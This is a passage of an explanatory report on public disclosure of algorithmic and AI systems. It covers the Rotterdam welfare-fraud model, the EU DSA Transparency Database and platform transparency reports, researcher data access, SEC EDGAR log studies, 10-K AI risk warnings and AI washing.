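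The Rotterdam release is a poor model for routine oversight, though. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries over two years, went through appeals or long correspondence in almost all of them, and paid fees in countries such as Ireland. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, and it released the most sensitive part, data about people on welfare, by mistake. A city has good reason not to send journalists such data, even without names, and a more careful official would have removed it. Vetted access, like that which European law gives some researchers to platform data, could allow the same tests without depending on an error.

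Rotterdam had already paused the system in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The articles appeared more than a year later, in March 2023, so the investigation didn't stop the system either. The journalists added proof of how the discrimination worked, and Lighthouse published its methods and shared data and scripts in public repositories for others to use. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) drew on the investigation in an academic study of the system, and Lighthouse later analysed Amsterdam's attempt to build an unbiased fraud model.

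## Platform transparency reports and the EU database of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, makes online platforms publish information before anyone asks for it, whereas agencies answer freedom of information requests one at a time and often late. Whenever a platform removes a post, disables a product listing or suspends an account in the EU, it must explain the decision to the user and send a copy of the explanation to a public database. The home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion of these records from 367 platforms over 180 days. Many researchers have analysed the records, and much of their published work is about defects in them.

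### What platforms must publish

The DSA's strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform counts its own users, although the Commission may also use other sources.

Platforms disclose their content moderation (decisions to restrict what users post) in two overlapping ways. The older is the transparency report, which counts the items a platform removed and the complaints it received over a period, and gives the error rate of its automated systems. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, every intermediary service has had to publish one at least once a year since February 2024. Very large platforms publish one every six months.

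The other is the statement of reasons, the explanation a user receives after a restriction. Platforms must send each statement to the Commission's database "without undue delay", after removing personal data. Very large platforms began filing when the database opened on September 25, 2023, and other platforms had to start in February 2024.

Very large platforms must also keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a way to get data that platforms don't publish.

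### One record, field by field

The European Commission's *Research API*, a guide for people who query the database with their own programs, includes a record that Amazon's store filed in July 2024. The record shows how much a reader can learn from one statement.

A platform must enter at least one restriction, which can affect the visibility of the content, payments to the user, the service or the account. Amazon entered two restrictions, disabling access to a listing and partly suspending the service. A platform must also give the type of content, which here was a product.

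The platform must next give the basis for its decision. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires it to say whether the content is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms, name the rule in up to 500 characters, and explain in up to 2,000 why the content breaks it. A link to the rule is usually optional. Amazon named a German law on electronic equipment and explained that the listings did not meet the law's requirements.

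The platform must also fill in a field of up to 5,000 characters with the facts and circumstances behind the decision. It must pick one of 16 categories, such as self-harm or scams, and may add further categories and more precise keywords.

The remaining fields give the dates of the content and the restriction, the countries where the restriction applies, the language, what prompted the decision, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Amazon's restriction applied in Germany. The company acted on its own initiative, and the decision was partly automated.

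The record doesn't identify the product, the seller or the requirement that the listing failed. A newer record could at least identify the product, because the database has had a field for barcode numbers since July 2025, according to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers.

A reader still couldn't check whether Amazon was right, because the database never contains the moderated content. It is left out for good reason, since a public archive of removed posts would republish illegal material and people's private information. The database also leaves out how to appeal, which the copy sent to the user must explain, because appeal options matter only to that user, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

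In *Record Sufficiency* (2026), independent researcher Amadeus Brandes tested the EU database's format against ten questions that he argues any record of a decision should answer. He found that the database's fields cover four questions fully and two partly. There is no field for the other four: why the case was open to dispute, what the decision depends on, whether someone else could work through the decision again, and how to challenge it.

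Platforms could answer these questions in the free text, but they rarely do. Of 25 real statements from 25 platforms, only two addressed any of the four missing questions, and 18 did not explain in the text why the item broke the rule. The sample is small. A language model coded the statements, and Brandes checked the results.

### What platforms write

The main legal study of the database, *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), analysed 131 million records covering ten days in November 2023. The records came from 16 very large platforms, including shops and app stores as well as social media. At the time the format had 33 fields. Eight were always mandatory, 11 were mandatory under certain conditions and eight were optional. The documentation left the status of the other six unclear.

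The platforms filled in the mandatory field for facts and circumstances, but mostly with stock text. Google Shopping filed 52 percent of the records in the sample and used the same paragraph in 99.5 percent of its records. TikTok filed another 17 percent and used the sentence "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5 percent of its records. These two texts filled the field in more than two thirds of the sample. Facebook and Instagram used two standard texts between them, one for content and one for accounts, and both stated only that the item violated the terms of use.

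The DSA requires each statement to be "clear and specific". Kaushal and colleagues doubt that stock text meets this standard but call this a new legal question that needs more research. The duty to remove personal data is a weak excuse for stock text, because a platform can describe what was wrong with a post without naming anyone. AliExpress did so, though mostly in Chinese. It explained, for example, that a seller had chosen the wrong brand name for a product.

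The study also found that platforms based 99.8 percent of the decisions on their own terms of service and 0.2 percent on the law. Kaushal and colleagues infer from this that platforms prefer to enforce their own rules, and question how much the DSA adds.

However, the split between illegal content and breaches of terms depends on how platforms label their decisions. Nearly 8 percent of the decisions that Amazon filed as breaches of its terms cited German laws on packaging or electronic equipment. By the study's percentages, that is about 1.1 million records, four times the number that all platforms together labelled illegal. A researcher measuring illegal products in Germany would miss these records by searching for the label "illegal".

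### How researchers caught X

Since outsiders can't see the moderated content, they need a second source to check the records. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, used the platforms' own transparency reports. They analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 25, 2023 to January 2, 2024. (That was 24 percent of the database. Google Shopping alone had filed more than a billion records.)

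X, formerly Twitter, published a detailed report covering August 28 to October 20, 2023. X reported 56,000 actions on content, 36.5 percent of them automated, and 2 million actions on accounts, 74.3 percent of them automated. That comes to about 1.5 million automated actions. But X marked all 466,400 of its records in the database as involving no automation, either in finding the content or in deciding what to do about it.

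Other fields made X's records even less believable. X reported that it had made every decision on the day the user posted the content, which would be very hard for people to do without software. It also classed 99.8 percent of the content as "synthetic media", a category for material such as AI-generated images. But in its transparency report, the most common violations were violent speech and abuse for content, and spam and manipulation for accounts.

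The comparison showed that X had either mislabelled its records or failed to file a large number of them. X filed only decisions about illegal content in the database, while its report covered all its moderation, including 1.89 million actions against accounts for spam and manipulation. Automation may be missing from the database because people reviewed all the illegal content and software handled the spam, but X would then have left most of its moderation out of the database.

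The same method found smaller discrepancies elsewhere. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated removal but marked none of their database records as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Meta, which owns both, counts later quality checks by staff as human involvement. TikTok reported removing 45 percent of non-advertising content automatically, while the database figure was 95 percent, though the two periods only partly overlapped.

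Snapchat attributed hundreds of records to "trusted flaggers", organisations that the authorities appoint to report illegal content, before the authorities had appointed any. This seems to have been an honest mistake, since Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name.

The finished study can't have prompted the Commission's formal proceedings against X, because the Commission opened them in December 2023, before the 100 days were over. Publicity also didn't make X correct its records. A later study compared the earlier records with those from July 24 to October 31, 2024, and found that X still marked 99 percent as purely manual and classed almost everything as synthetic media.

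### 1.58 billion records and an election

The later study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), examined whether platforms changed their moderation around the European Parliament elections of June 6 to 9, 2024. It used 1.58 billion records that the same eight platforms had filed about decisions from March to October, and looked for changes in the number of decisions and in how quickly platforms acted.

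The researchers found no clear shift around the elections. They did find sudden spikes, and compared the records from five of them with those from the surrounding days. On May 10, for example, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts for operating outside the platform's intended scope. The records were so generic that the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to the election.

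Shahi and colleagues linked only one spike to the election with confidence. On September 11, LinkedIn acted on a surge of comments it labelled as misinformation under the category for harm to civic discourse or elections. The comments were about 45 days old, and Shahi and colleagues date them to the period between the parliamentary vote and the election of the Commission's president on July 18. But 45 days before September 11 is July 28, after both votes, so LinkedIn's choice of category is much better evidence of a link to the election than the timing.

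According to the study, the absence of a wider change may mean that the platforms moderated as usual or that they changed their approach in ways that the records don't capture. On average, platforms put 41 percent of their decisions in a category called "scope of platform service", down from 43 percent in the database's first 100 days. The category covered nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields.

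The Commission has since revised the categories. The current list no longer includes "scope of platform service", but it includes "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is now first in the home page's list of most reported violations. In their study of the first 100 days, Trujillo and colleagues recommended making the detailed keywords mandatory, but the keywords are still optional.

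Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Big data, small answers* that better data from platforms wouldn't be enough. They evaluated the database against the DSA's three aims for it: transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content. They concluded that its design hinders these aims even before anyone analyses the records. They also ran statistical models on 3.52 billion records from 20 months to test whether the data could explain how severely platforms restrict content, when they call it illegal and how fast they act. Because the data's quality is poor, they treat the results as a test of the database rather than as findings about the platforms.

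Suppose a platform reports 10,000 hate speech removals to the EU database in one month and 20,000 in the next. Users may have posted more hate speech, or the platform may have become better at finding it, tightened its rules, or started using a different category. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how much content users posted in total and how much hate speech the platform missed, but the database has no field for either. It also doesn't record how many people saw a post before the platform removed it, so it can't show how far illegal content spread.

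Even simple comparisons of the data can mislead. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms took an average of 458 days to moderate content posted before the database opened and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards, and they suggest that platforms may have become faster. But the average would have fallen steeply even if the platforms had changed nothing, because the sample ended on November 28, 2023. Content posted after the opening could be at most 64 days old when it was moderated, while some of the older content had been online for years.

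*Trading nuance for scale* (2025) is more hopeful. It reports a strong correlation between automation and the speed of moderation, and argues that the database may let more people take part in governing platforms. But the correlation depends on platforms labelling automation correctly, which X evidently did not do.

### File sizes, retention and query limits

The European Commission lets anyone download the complete daily files, but their size is an obstacle. According to the documentation for its *DSA Transparency database tools*, a free software package for analysing the data, the files took up 4.1 terabytes in total in October 2024 and were growing by 5 to 10 gigabytes a day. Analysing the full database also requires about 300 gigabytes of fast temporary storage for each month of data. A university research group can manage this, but a local journalist or a small campaign group would struggle.

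The package can reduce the whole collection to about one gigabyte by merging identical records and counting them. The Commission also publishes "light" daily files, which omit the long text fields and the countries where each restriction applies. Trujillo and colleagues used the light files for the first 100 days because they considered the missing fields uninformative for their purposes. Someone studying how platforms explain their decisions would need the full files.

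The Research API lets a program query the database, but users must email a help desk to get access. Each query can run for at most 30 seconds and return at most 1,000 rows or 5 megabytes, and there is no way to request the next 1,000 rows. At the rate shown on the database's home page, platforms file about 245 records a second, so 1,000 rows cover roughly four seconds of filings. The limits matter less for counting, because a query can return the number of records in a category without listing them, and the Commission intends the API for that kind of work.

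The search page and the API, which are the easier tools to use, cover only the past six months of records. The *General FAQ* states that daily files stay online for 540 days, after which the European Commission moves them to internal storage and keeps only aggregate statistics on the public dashboard, for five years. This seems to conflict with the Commission's *Explore Data Overview*, which gives five years for downloads as well.

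If the 540-day limit applies, the file for the database's first day would have left the download page in March 2025, a month before the study of the first 100 days appeared in its final form. Anyone who wanted to repeat the analysis from the original files would then have needed a copy from someone who had saved them. (New York's hiring audits created a similar problem for researchers, on a far smaller scale.)

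Researchers also have to look for errors themselves. Shahi and colleagues found more than 12,000 records from a single day in which TikTok had supposedly moderated content before the user posted it. These were only about 0.1 percent of TikTok's records for that day, but an automatic check could have rejected them when TikTok filed them.

Even so, the database has more documented use than most algorithm registers. Most known users are academics. Others include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, which processed the data for a report on whether the DSA affects speech outside Europe. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that other countries will learn little about this unless the EU changes its reporting requirements.

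### A common template for the reports

Until 2025, each platform chose the format and categories of its transparency report, and reporting periods differed. Researchers had to compare reports with the database by hand. On July 1, 2025, a Commission regulation introduced a common, machine-readable template with fixed reporting periods. Platforms published their first reports under it in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025, and very large platforms published a second round in August.

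In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) used a program to repeat the earlier comparison on the first round of reports. They collected all 630 million records that the eight social media platforms had filed in those six months and checked them against the reports. The largest category was decisions that platforms had taken on their own initiative under their own terms. The two sources' counts for each platform should have been about the same.

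| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| YouTube (other content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
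| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

These totals let outsiders estimate how many records should exist, which they can't do in most disclosure regimes. In 2024 Kaushal and colleagues couldn't tell whether a platform with few records was breaking the law or just moderating little. Under the template, X's own report shows nearly 21 million decisions of a kind for which it filed no records.

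Sometimes the database contained more decisions than the platform's own report. For decisions that followed a user's notice of illegal content, Snapchat had about 1.76 million records in the database but only 2,961 in its report.

A mismatch between a platform's transparency report and its database records doesn't show which figure is wrong. The platform may count differently in each, and Trujillo and colleagues stress that they can't identify the causes. They also can't detect decisions that a platform left out of both. X's reports were much better than its database records, which suggests to them that separate teams produce the two.

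The template also requires platforms to state how accurate their automated moderation is, using standard measures. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 (the share of flagged items that break the rules) and a recall of 0.52 (the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches).

Suppose users publish a million posts, 100 of which break the rules, and the system flags 52 of those and 2 harmless ones. Its accuracy is above 99.99 percent and 96 percent of its flags are right, but it missed almost half of the violations. A reader who saw only the accuracy figure would think the system was nearly perfect.

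YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means that its systems catch 15 of every 10,000 violations. Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable. Only Facebook and Instagram reported these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, as instructed. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, and Pinterest reported them by neither language nor country.

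Some of the user numbers were also implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Businesses and tourists can count as users too, but adding all 8.5 million Dutch enterprises and 2 million monthly visitors brings the total to only 28.5 million. Google blamed the difficulty of tracking people across devices, although its figures were for signed-in users. It had also entered only a link to a PDF in the template's field for these numbers.

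Some platforms also filed late. LinkedIn and Snapchat typically sent their records to the database on the day of the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9, and X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period. The DSA doesn't define "undue delay", so it is hard to be certain that even these delays were violations.

All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness. The template's main achievement so far is that outsiders can use a program to find such problems across all the platforms at once. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission run automatic checks on each report before it is published. These would catch wrong country codes and missing figures, but not a false number in the right format.

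### Advertising archives

A very large platform must keep each advertisement in a searchable public archive while it runs and for a year afterwards, with information on who paid for it, whom it targeted and how many people it reached. Unlike the moderation database, the archive contains the content itself, so a reader can examine a misleading advertisement directly.

The Commission has tested some archives as part of its enforcement work. In May 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok's archive lacked necessary information about the content of advertisements, the users they targeted and who had paid for them. TikTok promised changes, and the Commission made those promises legally binding in December 2025.

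The Commission took a harder line with X. On December 5, 2025, it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine covered three breaches, none of which concerned X's records in the moderation database. X's advertising archive left out the content of advertisements and the legal entities paying for them, and made users wait excessively for results. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data. Finally, the Commission found X's blue checkmark deceptive because anyone could pay for one without a meaningful identity check.

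### Access for researchers under Article 40

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access to platform data. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure may use data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. "Vetted" researchers can also request internal data. They must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge and get approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA.

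A data request must be for research on "systemic risks" or on how platforms deal with them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) lists four kinds of risk: the spread of illegal content, and threats to democratic processes, fundamental rights and public health. This covers a lot of research, but the request must also be "necessary and proportionate". *Seeing in the dark* argues that this test may hinder good research, because platforms have refused to share data in the past, so researchers know too little to show in advance exactly what they need. People who request government records about algorithms face much the same difficulty.

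Access to internal data under Article 40 could resolve several of the problems with the database. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose checking the reports and the database against the platforms' internal data, which could show which of two conflicting totals is right. The Commission also recommends Article 40 to researchers who want to see the content behind particular records. Each record has a platform-assigned identifier, so a vetted researcher could draw a random sample of records and ask the platform for the posts. Such a sample would let people outside the platforms measure how often moderation decisions are wrong, which they currently cannot do.

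It is too early to judge how well vetted access works, because the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025. The Commission's overview describes the procedure and a pilot project but doesn't give the number of requests researchers have made or had approved.

Researchers have more experience with public data, and much of it is bad. Trujillo and colleagues already cited widespread obstacles in their study of the first 100 days. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. It also objected to X's terms of service, which banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (copying web pages with a program).

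## Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission

Governments that run algorithm registers don't seem to publish visitor figures, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has published the server logs of its filing database, EDGAR, going back to 2003. Researchers have used the logs to count the people who request a company's annual report and to identify some of the investors among them.

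### Annual reports and risk factors

Every public company in the United States must file an annual report (Form 10-K), which anyone can read for free on EDGAR. Companies also file a shorter report each quarter (Form 10-Q), a notice of major events between reports (Form 8-K), and a proxy statement before shareholders vote.

All 10-Ks follow the same outline. Item 1 describes the business, and Item 1A, the risk factors, covers the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A false or incomplete 10-K can lead to SEC action, lawsuits by investors or criminal charges against executives, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). Job applicants have no comparable right to sue under New York City's hiring law.

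No SEC rule specifically requires companies to disclose their use of AI, according to *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026), a survey of AI disclosures by the law firm Mayer Brown. That was still true in late October 2026. An SEC advisory committee had made a proposal on the subject, but it was not a rule, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). A company must discuss AI only where it is material, roughly meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

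This gives companies scope discretion over what a report contains, but not over whether to file one. If a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants, the bank may decide that the cost is too small to matter to shareholders and leave it out. A 10-K that doesn't mention AI is therefore another form of null compliance.

### Twenty-eight requests

Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, studied EDGAR logs from 2003 to 2012. They found that investors requested the average publicly traded company's annual report only 28.4 times around its filing, and concluded that investors generally don't do fundamental research on stocks. According to a passage from the paper reproduced in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?*, this count covers the day of filing and the next day. Over five days, the average rises only to 28.9. The median company's report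 had nine requests on the filing day.

The logs record the time of each request, the filing, and a partly masked IP address (the number that identifies a computer or network on the internet). To count people, researchers must remove robots. According to the University of Notre Dame, Loughran and McDonald's dataset leaves out requests from programs that identify themselves as web crawlers, requests for index pages, and requests that the server didn't fulfil normally. It then treats any IP address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot.

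The threshold is an imperfect way to tell people from robots. A program that stops at 49 downloads counts as a person, and an office whose staff share one address may count as a robot. Ryans's *Using the EDGAR log file data set* compared three methods of counting human views. The methods agreed on 96 percent of users, but their counts for sample 10-Ks could differ by up to 27 percent. Including repeat views by the same user could distort the counts by up to 36 percent. Errors of this size are too small to raise a count of 28 requests into the hundreds.

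The logs also exclude people who read filings elsewhere, such as on the company's website, Yahoo! Finance or a Bloomberg terminal. They exclude readers of paper copies too, which Romanek (2018), in *'Big Brother' is Watching You (Reading That Proxy)*, says he would still request if he were an institutional investor. Company websites may account for few of the missing readers. *Information acquisition and expected returns* (Li and Sun, 2017) cites General Electric's finance chief, who said that people had downloaded the company's 2013 annual report from its website just 800 times. EDGAR recorded 21,987 downloads of the same report in the year after filing. Only 4,325 came in the first two months, so a two-day window would miss most of the downloads.

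Data vendors are probably a bigger omission. A vendor's program can download a report once for thousands of subscribers, and the robot filter may remove even that one download. The figure of 28 is therefore closer to a minimum number of early readers than an estimate of the total. *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, 2015) used logs from 2008 to 2011 and found that the average human user visited very few times per quarter, while a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings.

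Researchers have made less use of the newer logs. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015), a page it still updates, offers logs from January 2003 to June 2017 and from May 2020 to June 2025. Logs for the period in between are no longer available, and the second set contains different variables, partly because freedom of information law protects some of the data. There doesn't seem to be a published count of human readers from the newer logs comparable to Loughran and McDonald's figure of 28, which dates from well before investors could ask a chatbot to summarise a filing.

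Some investors now use ChatGPT when they trade. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study that found lower trading volumes during ChatGPT outages, especially in the shares of companies with fresh news. The logs of EDGAR, the SEC's filing database, can't show how many people read a filing through a chatbot.

Between 2009 and 2011 the SEC phased in a requirement to file financial statements in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that a program can extract it. Retail investors have used XBRL less than the SEC expected. Access logs show that users requested the ordinary web page of a 10-K much more often than the raw XBRL files or the Excel version.

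### Programs that download filings

Machines download far more filings than people do. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) counted an IP address as a machine if it downloaded filings from more than 50 different companies in a day, and also counted crawlers that identified themselves. By that measure, machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 percent.

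Cao and colleagues also matched the heaviest machine downloaders to institutional investors. Half of the top ten were hedge funds known for computer-driven trading, such as Two Sigma and D.E. Shaw. Trading started sooner after a new filing if the company's earlier filings had attracted many machine downloads. When those downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first profitable trade came 13 to 22 seconds earlier.

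Not all of the 165 million downloads count as uses. Loughran told Quartz that many of the downloaders are programmers looking for text to train their algorithms on (Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use*).

In *Market Efficiency When Machines Access Information*, Barbopoulos, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for 8-Ks, the notices companies file about major events. Human views stayed at about 300,000 a year from 2003 to 2016, while machine views rose from 570,000 in 2008 to 8.78 million in 2016, when 62 percent of them came from rented cloud computers. When cloud computers viewed a filing more, the share price drifted or reversed less in the following weeks, which suggests that the price reflected the news sooner.

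Barbopoulos and colleagues used unplanned outages of cloud services to test whether machines reading EDGAR filings make prices adjust more efficiently. Prices adjusted less efficiently during the outages, but outages can also disrupt trading systems and news services, so the researchers don't attribute the whole effect to machines reading EDGAR. The benefit was largest for filings full of numbers and weaker for narrative ones. Warnings about AI are mostly narrative, so they may benefit less, although today's language models interpret prose much better than the software of 2016 did.

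### Votes and share prices

Some large investors open filings before they vote. *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance* (Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry, 2019) identified 89 mutual fund families in the logs from 2011 to 2017, using the fact that large investors often own whole blocks of IP addresses. It counted their views of proxy statements, the documents that explain what shareholders will vote on. The five largest families viewed the proxy statements of 29 percent of the companies in their portfolios.

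That attention was uneven. In a given year, 5 percent of the companies were viewed by none of the 89 fund families, 17 percent by only one, and 6 percent by more than ten. Funds that did more research were more likely to disagree with Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors how to vote, when a meeting had one particularly controversial item. If the research informed the vote, this counts as use in the strict sense, but a fund that already planned to disagree might also read more to prepare its case.

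The published version of the study, Iliev, Kalodimos and Lowry (2021), deals with this problem by using the timing of company meetings. More than half of all meetings fall in a busy spring season, when funds have less time for each company. According to Drexel LeBow's *Investors' Attention to Corporate Governance*, a summary by one author's business school, the study found that more research led companies to cut capital spending by 14.8 percent and mergers and acquisitions by 19.7 percent. Few studies of disclosure measure such changes in the disclosing companies' own conduct. The estimate depends on the assumption that companies that meet in spring don't differ in some other way that affects their spending.

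Requests for filings also predict share prices. Li and Sun counted the IP addresses that searched for each company's filings from 2003 to 2014, excluding robots, and subtracted the number expected from features such as the company's size and trading volume. They then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest difference and selling the tenth with the lowest. The strategy earned 0.52 to 0.82 percent a month, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Searches for 10-Ks accounted for most of the effect. When they gave larger companies more weight, the gain fell to about 0.3 percent and was mostly not statistically significant, so the result applies mainly to small companies.

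The paper's explanation is that investors research stocks they expect to rise. The logs can't show whether those investors learned something from the filing or already had a reason to be interested.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) provides stronger evidence that the text itself contains valuable information. It compares each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with those from a year earlier, using several measures of similarity. One divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. For example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.83.

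Most companies reuse the text of last year's filing, so a change often means something has happened. About 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone. A simulated portfolio earned up to 7 percent a year, adjusted for risk, by buying shares in the companies with the fewest changes and betting against those with the most. It earned over 22 percent when based only on changes to the risk factors section, but this estimate must rest on fewer years, because the SEC did not extend that section to annual reports until 2005.

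Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with Baxter, a maker of medical products. In its 10-K for 2008, Baxter warned of possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump. Its next 10-K, filed in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The share price didn't react. About two months later, the New York Times reported a regulatory crackdown on such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares fell by more than 20 percent in two weeks.

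The researchers also used EDGAR's logs to find reports that many investors had downloaded together with the previous year's version. Changes in those reports predicted later returns less well than changes in other reports, and share prices reacted more when those reports came out. It seems investors could understand the changes but usually didn't look for them.

### AI in the risk factors

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-Ks, from over 7,000 companies, for words related to AI. The share that mentioned AI in the risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. (Companies filed most of the reports for 2024 in early 2025.) The share that mentioned it in the business description rose more slowly, from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent.

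In 2024, about 26 percent of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. They made up three fifths of all the companies that warned about AI. Some face real risks from other people's AI, such as automated cyberattacks or new competitors. Others may have added the warning because other companies were doing so.

The researchers also read the warnings about AI from 50 companies: the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk but didn't mention it as part of their business. The warnings were most often about legal and competitive risks. The researchers found none about job losses, environmental harm or dangerous capabilities, though AI developers cover dangerous capabilities in separate safety frameworks.

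Much of the language was generic. Meta, for instance, wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Some companies were more open. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies said that neither its sponsor nor its portfolio companies could fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs. The finding that most of the text is generic is less certain than the 43 percent figure, because the researchers had no systematic measure of vagueness and only 20 of the 50 companies came from a random sample of all filers.

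Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 444 S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI in their 10-Ks for 2024, up from 55 for 2019. The average number of AI-related terms per filing rose from about one to 19.

There doesn't seem to be an equally broad count for the reports companies filed in 2026. In *AI Disclosure in 10-K Filings*, Deo (2026) found that companies' language about AI changes over time, differs by industry, and reflects more than whether a company has adopted AI. Mayer Brown, whose survey covers filings from 2025 and 2026, still advises companies to define their AI terms clearly and avoid exaggeration.

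The method in *Lazy Prices* would have been hard to apply to the first wave of AI warnings. When thousands of companies add similar paragraphs within two years, the addition reveals little about any one of them. Later edits could be more informative, for example if a company that had warned its AI "may" produce errors began to describe the cost of correcting them.

### Why the warnings are vague

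Lawyers have good reasons to write this way. If a company doesn't mention a risk and its share price later falls because of that risk, investors can claim the company hid it. Cohen and colleagues note that claims about omitted bad news have dominated shareholder class actions. A general warning has almost no downside, whereas a specific disclosure, such as a product's error rate, could alarm customers, help competitors and give a plaintiff something to quote.

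Warnings also tend to accumulate. A 1995 law protects companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if the forecasts come with cautionary language. Cohen and colleagues cite a study by Nelson and Pritchard, who found that companies changed this language more when their risk of being sued was higher but didn't remove old warnings once the risk fell.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, wants to cut back the risk factors section. He was a commissioner in 2005, and recalled in a February 2026 speech that regulators had expected "two or three pages" of risk factors, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of 13 pages for the section in recent Fortune 500 filings. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), Atkins also complained that companies' required disclosures don't always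 reflect what a reasonable investor would consider important.

One of his ideas is a shared list of common hazards that companies could refer to instead of repeating, according to a copy of the law firm's article on Mondaq. Another is to protect companies from liability if they leave out the effects of widely publicised events. Andrew Behar, who runs the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, criticised the timing, telling Bloomberg Government that the SEC seemed to be suppressing information just as AI made it possible to handle more (*Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, 2026).

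*Lazy Prices* gives some support to both longer and shorter risk factor sections. Changes to the risk factors were the most valuable text in the report, so investors could lose useful information if companies wrote less. But the researchers suspect that investors missed the changes partly because the reports had become so long and complex, and a shorter section would make them easier to see.

### AI washing

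Vague warnings are one problem, and another is "AI washing", which means overstating what a company's AI can do, misdescribing how the company uses it, or making claims about its performance without evidence.

A 10-K is useful evidence in such cases because it records what the company told investors and when. If a company's 10-K says that its software handles 90 percent of customers' orders without human help, internal records showing that staff stepped in on most orders would prove the claim false. Investigators would struggle to build the same case on a sentence like Meta's, which contains no claim that a record could contradict. The threat of liability therefore discourages companies from making specific claims as well as false ones.

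The SEC has so far brought few AI-related cases against established companies. Bloomberg Government counted 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most concerned promotional schemes or share offerings that never happened, and only three involved public companies, all small. The count excludes the SEC's own administrative proceedings, such as its 2025 case against Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company, for misleading statements about its AI product. Shareholders have also sued companies for failing to warn them adequately about risks from AI.

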